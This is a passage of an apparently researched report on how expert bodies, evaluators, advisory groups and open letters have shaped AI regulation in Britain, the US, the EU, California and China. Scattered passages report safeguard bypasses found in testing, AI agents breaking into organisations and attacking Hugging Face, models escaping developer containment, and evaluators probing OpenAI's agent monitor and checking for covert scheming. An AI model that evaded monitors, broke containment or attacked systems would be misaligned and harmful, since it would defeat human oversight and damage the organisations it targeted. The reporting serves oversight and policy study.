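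Some of the institute's findings appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it includes the findings of the British and American institutes "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. The British institute also publishes its own research, including its first Frontier AI Trends Report, released in December 2025 and based on two years of testing. It found that models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. The time testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The report does not aim to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's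 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and OTA's reports did not either.

The institute's staff can brief ministers without waiting for an invitation to a hearing. Since July 2026 it has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, oversees it. Leung also became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI in 2025. She and the institute's staff can reach decision-makers more directly than any university researcher can, but most of their advice is private, so outsiders usually see only the announcements that follow.

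### From a test to an official response

In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and reported that it could exploit security weaknesses. Later that month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported her plan to cooperate with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and to publish advice in July on testing models.

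In May Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information and research and might exchange staff. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* linked the agreement to new findings from the British institute that AI's cyber abilities were improving rapidly. In October Narayan said the government would use advanced models to find weaknesses in its own systems. He also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

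The test influenced what Kendall said in April, because she mentioned it, but its effect on the October plans is much less certain. By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real organisations, which would have been enough reason on its own to change the bill.

The American government also responded to Mythos, but to a warning from its developer, Anthropic, rather than from the British institute. The Center for American Progress traces a presidential order of June 2026 on AI security to Anthropic's announcement of the model in April. A developer's statement can therefore prompt a government to act as quickly as a test by a state institute can. However, only an institute or another outside tester can tell ministers whether the developer has exaggerated or left something out.

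### When access depends on another country

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had not given anyone outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. British ministers and officials spent the following weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies, including at a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

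On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine described this as a resumption after an American block, but ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear from his announcement whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

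Britain has some of the most experienced government AI testers in the world, but most of the models they test come from American companies. Only those companies can provide their models before release, and the US government can press them not to. A larger British budget would not solve this problem. If the companies withheld unreleased models, the testers could still test released ones, but the results would come too late to affect the release.

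### New names and mandates

Governments have changed both the names and the priorities of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. However, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

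The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre still kept its main tasks of testing models, writing guidance and making voluntary agreements with companies. It also gained the task of defending American companies against foreign rules the administration considered burdensome.

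In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre's name changed again in October, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's officials to the White House.

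| Body | Names since its creation | Where it sits | How it gets unreleased models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (2025) | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Voluntary agreements | None |
| American centre | AI Safety Institute (2023), Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) | Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements | None |
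| EU AI Office | Same name since 2024 | European Commission | Can require information and run evaluations under the AI Act | Can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, gave other American agencies a larger part in testing. It asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency leads the classified process for deciding which models qualify, while the standards agency that houses the centre has a smaller role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would leave gaps if large developers refused to take part, if the definition covered too few models, or if 30 days were too short. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish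 it, according to the Center for American Progress. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the government examines.

Governments announced an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit in 2024. Its members compare methods and have run joint tests, including an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. That December the network too dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. Most member institutes are small. Japan's has about 23 staff, and Australia has budgeted A$29.9 million over four years for its institute. The network helps members avoid repeating each other's work on methods, but they cannot give each other access to unreleased models.

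Both the British and the American institutes survived a change of government. The British one has worked under three prime ministers, and the American one outlasted the presidential order under which it began. Their political leaders could still redirect them, since neither has a board like OTA's, which divided control between parties. OTA's closure shows that such a board gives only limited protection when a new majority controls the budget.

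### Technical fellowships

Fellowships are a cheaper way to bring technical knowledge into government. A non-profit organisation selects specialists and pays for them to work in a public office for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973.

TechCongress recruits people with technology experience to work in Congress, and more than 100 have taken part since its first fellows in 2016. It chooses fellows through written applications and interviews. They then meet congressional offices and committees to agree on a placement, usually for about a year. Stipends have generally been below $100,000 a year, much less than a frontier developer pays an experienced engineer.

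The Horizon fellowship, which focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, began in 2022 and has placed dozens of fellows. Candidates go through several rounds of selection and a training course before they look for a host. They can work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank for up to two years, and their pay depends on their experience and placement.

A fellow can read a technical paper the same afternoon and tell a senator whether a company's claim makes sense. In an office with few staff, the fellow may be the only person who can. But a fellow works for one office, whereas OTA served every committee, and fellows often leave just after learning how Congress works. The organisation that selects fellows also influences which experts Congress hears, and critics have questioned the donors who pay for some fellows.

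### Embedded outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but have a different employer. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that it signalled no government regulation would follow for now.

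Outside testers had worked under tighter limits. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before METR published them (METR, 2026).

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the evaluation. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. By that standard, Accenture has a conflict of interest, however carefully Faculty does its work.

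An arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October gives the evaluator METR more independence. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less independence. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

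OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

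In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the less demanding White House accord. The rule about conversations matters most when employees disagree with their managers, because an evaluator may have no other way to learn of a problem.

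OpenAI employees may also be afraid to speak. In October the company dismissed three of them, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

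The work published so far suggests that closer access is useful. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and a tester who receives only a finished model could not have done this work. In October and November METR also reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned behaviour and automated AI research.

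Even full access would not make test results fully reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to know whether they apply outside the settings of the test. State institutes have the same scientific problem, but they answer to a government rather than the company they are testing. Embedded evaluators currently see more of a company's internal work than a model test reveals, but the company decides whom to admit and how long they stay.

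## When have appointed expert groups shaped a law?

State institutes and embedded evaluators report on particular models. A government that wants a rule for all developers often appoints a group of outside experts to advise on what the rule should contain. Such a group's influence is easier to trace than that of a private briefing, because anyone can compare the group's published advice with the law. It is harder to tell what the government would have done without the advice. The fullest records come from the EU and California.

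### The EU's High-Level Expert Group

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, invited applications for an expert group on AI. It planned for up to 30 members and warned that their work would not bind it to any particular action. About 500 people and organisations applied, according to AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making and won a seat itself. In June the Commission appointed 52 experts (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018).

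Some members later left and others replaced them. The final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Breton (2022), then the commissioner responsible for the EU's internal market, gave these figures in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. He explained that the Commission had wanted companies of different sizes from different sectors because the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics.

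The Commission checked for conflicts of interest only among experts who applied in a personal capacity, such as university professors. It did not require company delegates to be free of such conflicts, since everyone knew whom they represented. This policy let companies help write advice on rules for their own products.

The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His examples included autonomous weapons and systems that score citizens on their behaviour. In *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament in March that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry dominated the guidelines. The final version, published that April, listed citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns"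 instead.

Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. DigitalEurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment, so the published account comes from the side that lost the argument. A section on long-term risks, including the danger of highly intelligent systems, also disappeared. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, confirmed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that it did not reach the final version.

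Metzinger accused the industry of ethics washing, by which he meant organising debates about ethics to delay binding law. Yet in a commentary reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best text in the world on the subject.

### What passed into the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, despite any hope among the companies that guidelines would replace regulation. The Act bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. It also bans certain forms of manipulation and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It does not ban Metzinger's other example, because it exempts military uses of AI.

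The expert group itself had moved towards a ban by then. In June 2019, two months after publishing the guidelines, it released policy recommendations in which it asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals. Industry was as well represented as before, so its share of the seats cannot explain why the group's position changed. Companies may have cared less about this ban because few of them sold such systems.

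The guidelines had a clearer effect on the rest of the Act. They set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The European Commission later credited these requirements with guiding its legislative work, and the introduction to the Act names the group and lists all seven. Several became legal duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must check the training data for bias, give users enough information to understand the results, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Environmental well-being, by contrast, appears mainly in provisions on voluntary codes.

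The group influenced the contents of the law more than the decision to have one. The Commission probably would have proposed a law without the group. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking the Commission presidency, and governments and researchers elsewhere were publishing similar principles.

Some of the group's members thought even this influence was too weak. The Commission set out its plans for regulation in a White Paper in February 2020. Two months later, two ethicists from the group wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

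The group also had little to do with the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, the part that matters most to frontier developers. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these duties. The group had finished its work two years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's success surprised European policy-makers and led them to revise the bill.

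### Independent chairs write a Code of Practice

The Act's new rules for general-purpose AI were short. They required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but left the details of how to do so to a Code of Practice. A company can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code or in some other way.

In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on safeguards. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies joined the process. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and released the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two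 months after the deadline in the Act.

These experts had more control over the wording than the earlier expert group because they wrote the rules themselves. The Commission still had to decide whether the Code was adequate, and in August 2025 it concluded that it was.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that AI companies had privileged access to the chairs. Developers attended special workshops with them, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they had little chance to speak. The Commission had announced these workshops at the start, reasoning that developers would have to follow the Code, and had promised to share minutes with all participants. The Act partly supports this arrangement because it lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code and gives other groups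 a supporting role.

Outsiders can read in the minutes what a company argued, but they cannot reply before the chairs have heard it. Comparing the drafts is a better test of whether the access mattered. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that developers would have to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider, and civil rights groups and several members of the European Parliament protested. The final Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

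This change suited the companies, which had objected that the Code went further than the Act. But some safety researchers also wanted the Code to concentrate on the most severe dangers, and it is unclear from the drafts whose arguments persuaded the chairs. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the final Code still calls for outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

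Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* calls the Code a voluntary tool for showing compliance.

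### The EU's scientific panel

The Act created a scientific panel of experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The Commission chooses up to 60 members through an open call. It must look for at least one qualified expert from each EU country and can appoint no more than three from any one of them. At least four-fifths of the members must be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. In practice, the limit of three also applied to countries outside Europe.

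During their two-year term, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. These rules are stricter than those for the 2018 group, in which nearly half the members represented industry.

The ban covers current ties, so former company employees can join. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. The rule is less clear about an expert whose employer has a contract with a provider. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November 2026 to evaluate OpenAI's models from inside the company. The regulation refers to the expert's own contracts, but the duty to declare interests is broad enough to cover an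 employer's.

Four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs also sit on the panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know the Code well, but they may find it harder than newcomers to tell the AI Office that part of it does not work. Another member, Alessandro Abate, is the AI Office's own Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The panel's rules require members to be independent of AI providers but do not bar them from holding a post with the regulator.

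The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk but the Commission has not yet classified it that way.

An alert needs a simple majority, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to respond. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce the risk, or close the alert without acting. The panel can also ask for a developer's internal information to help with one of its tasks. At least a third of the members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the office agrees, only the members assigned to the task, three at most, can see the information.

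The panel can force a regulator to consider a warning by a deadline, a power most advisers lack. But it cannot investigate a company without the AI Office's help. The office and the Commission's research service also run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. However, applications stayed open until September 2025, and the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first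 ten months.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests to more than 30 companies, one about the safety and security of advanced models and the other about training data and copyright.

The panel had its first visible role that autumn, when it held a special meeting on 9 October about AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and then supplied questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives this account and does not mention any qualified alert. Uuk (2026), in *The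 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a subject the panel had discussed at its October meeting.

The incidents were already public by then, so the AI Office did not need an alert to learn of them. An alert would be more useful if the panel noticed a danger before it reached the news.

### California: the fight over SB 1047

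In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced a bill, SB 1047. Chun and colleagues described it as arguably the strictest AI regulation proposed at the time. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

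The bill divided leading researchers. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported it as a modest precaution against severe harm. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it, and Li argued that developers would stop sharing models openly if they were liable for what others did with them. The two sides disagreed partly about factual questions, such as how soon models could help cause a catastrophe, and partly about how much openness to give up as a precaution.

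Both sides had conflicts of interest. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Li had co-founded an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against it. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. He gave up his stake in a start-up that tested AI systems after critics said the company could profit if the bill became law.

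Chun and colleagues count ten major revisions to the bill. In one of them, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited when the state could sue before any harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. OpenAI, Google and several members of Congress from California had asked for changes or a veto, so he may have had other reasons too.

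### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state design rules for AI. They were Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Newsom chose all three himself, without an open call. The group included a prominent opponent of the bill but none of its best-known scientific supporters.

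The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June, after a round of public comments. The report uses the history of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue that the public suffers when companies keep evidence of harm to themselves. It recommends that developers disclose more about safety, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside experts assess models. It does not endorse a particular bill.

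Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and set out plans for a public computing centre. After the group published its final report, he added rules on transparency and incident reports, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law also mentions the group's work.

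| Recommendation | In SB 1047 (vetoed) | In SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose how they manage safety | Publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts removed | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| The state should collect reports of serious incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
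| Outside experts should assess models | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | No compulsory audit; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |

SB 53's provisions on disclosure and incidents closely match the report, but its provision on outside assessment is weaker than the group advised. Wiener's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. The law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose work involves the most serious risks, while the report had discussed protecting a wider group, including contractors.

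All three recommendations in the table had already appeared in some form in SB 1047, and Wiener had proposed the whistleblower rules again before the group published a draft. Without the group, California might well have passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and public computing. The group's report gave Wiener a reason to add more to the bill, and it made it harder for Newsom to veto the bill, because he would have had to reject advice from experts he had picked.

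SB 53 left out the 2024 bill's shutdown and audit requirements and its special liability for catastrophes, which had caused much of the opposition. The largest developers had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and most of them signed the EU's Code in the summer of 2025, so the new law required little that they had not already agreed to elsewhere. Anthropic endorsed it. These changes might have been enough for Newsom to sign a transparency law without any report, but Wiener's timing suggests that the report at least brought the broader version forward.

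### US federal boards with little to show in law

California's group advised a governor while a willing legislator had a bill ready. Most federal AI boards have had neither advantage. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 law, and the Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members in 2022, including several from large technology companies. Federal rules required a balanced membership and public meetings. The committee published dozens of findings and recommendations, including some on giving agencies more AI leaders and promoting the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

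Some of these ideas resembled parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. But the order drew on many sources, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress passed no general law on AI safety that could have included the committee's advice.

In April 2024 the secretary of homeland security appointed the first 22 members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board to advise on protecting services such as electricity and water. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Fei-Fei Li, the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, and some civil rights leaders. Seven months later the department published a framework, based on the board's work, that suggested voluntary duties for AI developers and the companies that run those services. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees.

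The National Security Commission on AI, a federal body that worked from 2018 to 2021 under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had a much greater effect. It gave Congress draft legal text along with its advice. Members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners, and copied many of the commission's proposals into the annual defence acts. These provisions mostly concerned research, military staff and the government's own use of AI, so legislators did not have to impose new duties on technology companies.

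### How Chinese experts influence regulation

Chun and colleagues, citing the researcher Matt Sheehan, describe Chinese regulation as a process in which mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks help to work out the details. Scholars write articles about a new problem, officials consult some of them in private, and a ministry then publishes a draft for comment. The central government keeps the final say and checks that the rules fit its political aims.

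China loosened its 2023 rules on generative AI while drafting them. The April draft made companies responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate. Chinese legal scholars and companies warned that no developer could guarantee this. The July version only required companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. The scholars' criticism probably helped, but the government also had its own reasons to loosen the rules, including a desire for faster economic growth. Officials do not publish the comments they receive, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

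State laboratories and institutes have more influence over technical standards. In 2024, a national standards committee that includes such institutes and large companies published requirements for generative AI. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that could lead its model to produce forbidden content, and a human reviewer must judge at least 90% of a sample of answers acceptable. Regulators use the document when they decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public, although it is not a law. A test method written by engineers can therefore affect companies more directly than a professor's proposal for a statute. The test also serves political goals, since the forbidden content includes criticism of the state as well as dangerous material.

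Experts have had less success with broader legislation. In 2023 and 2024 two groups of Chinese legal scholars, one led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published complete drafts of a national AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, had put such a law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but the plans for 2025 no longer listed it. Instead, in late 2025 the legislature amended the cybersecurity law to include a short provision on AI that supports research and calls for better monitoring of risks.

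| Group | Selection | Mandate | Openness | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group, 2018–2020 | Open call; Commission chose 52 | Ethics guidelines and policy advice, not binding | Public drafts and reports; internal debates known mainly through members | Strong on duties for high-risk systems; none on general-purpose AI |
| EU Code of Practice, 2024–2025 | AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs; nearly 1,000 others joined | Write detailed rules under the AI Act | Drafts published; separate workshops for developers | Very strong: the chairs wrote the text that signatories follow |
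| EU scientific panel, since 2026 | Open call; Commission chose 60 | Advise the AI Office and issue alerts | Members and their interests published; company data confidential | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic; no known alert |
| California working group, 2024–2025 | Governor named three leaders | Recommend principles for frontier AI | Draft open to comment; final report public | Strong on disclosure and incident reports; weak on outside assessment |
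| US National AI Advisory Committee, from 2022 | Department of Commerce | Advise the president and the federal AI office | Public meetings and reports | Little in law |
| US Homeland Security board, 2024–2025 | Secretary of the department | Advise on AI in essential services | Framework public; meetings mostly closed | Voluntary framework only |
| Chinese scholars and state institutes | Ministries and standards bodies choose whom to consult | Comment on drafts and write technical standards | Drafts public; comments and private advice usually not | Likely on the 2023 rules; clear on technical standards; little on a general AI law |

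## How has the public taken part?

Members of the public can comment on draft rules, but they rarely sit on the expert groups that write them. Researchers also inform people about AI through courses, books and interviews, and appeal for their support, usually in open letters. In public deliberation, residents question experts, discuss an issue among themselves and send their recommendations to officials.

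### Informing the public

In 2018, the University of Helsinki and a Finnish technology company launched Elements of AI, a free online course meant to teach 1% of Finns the basics of AI. More than a million people worldwide have since signed up. Other researchers reach the public through the press. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and gave dozens of interviews.

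In both cases the researchers decide what people need to know, and the audience has no way to pass its views on to decision-makers. In a survey of British attitudes to science, Ipsos (2026) found that fewer people felt informed than before and that people wanted involvement and dialogue. More courses and interviews would not provide either.

### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer paused. Some people listed as signatories said they had never signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. The British government published its AI policy the same day as the letter and promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

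Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at first, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They did not ask for any particular measure, which made it easier for rivals to sign.

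Governments noticed the statement quickly. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced the Bletchley summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. But Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies a week before the statement appeared, so he may have been planning to act anyway.

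In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it was safe. The statement gives no method for measuring public buy-in. The AI Safety Newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety publishes, reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Some letters address employers instead of governments. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

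### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development across the industry.

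Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that signatories of the open letter included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An unofficial copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324. He also described another open letter from the same weeks, which defended openly shared AI models. Anthropic did not sign that letter.

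The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

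OpenAI's managers also contributed to the appeal. Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about slowing development. OpenAI published its own statement of support, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces. The signatures show that many employees agreed with the text, but a company it would affect had helped to write it.

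The employees had asked government for help because competition stopped their companies from slowing down. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead urged the companies to work together on pacing.

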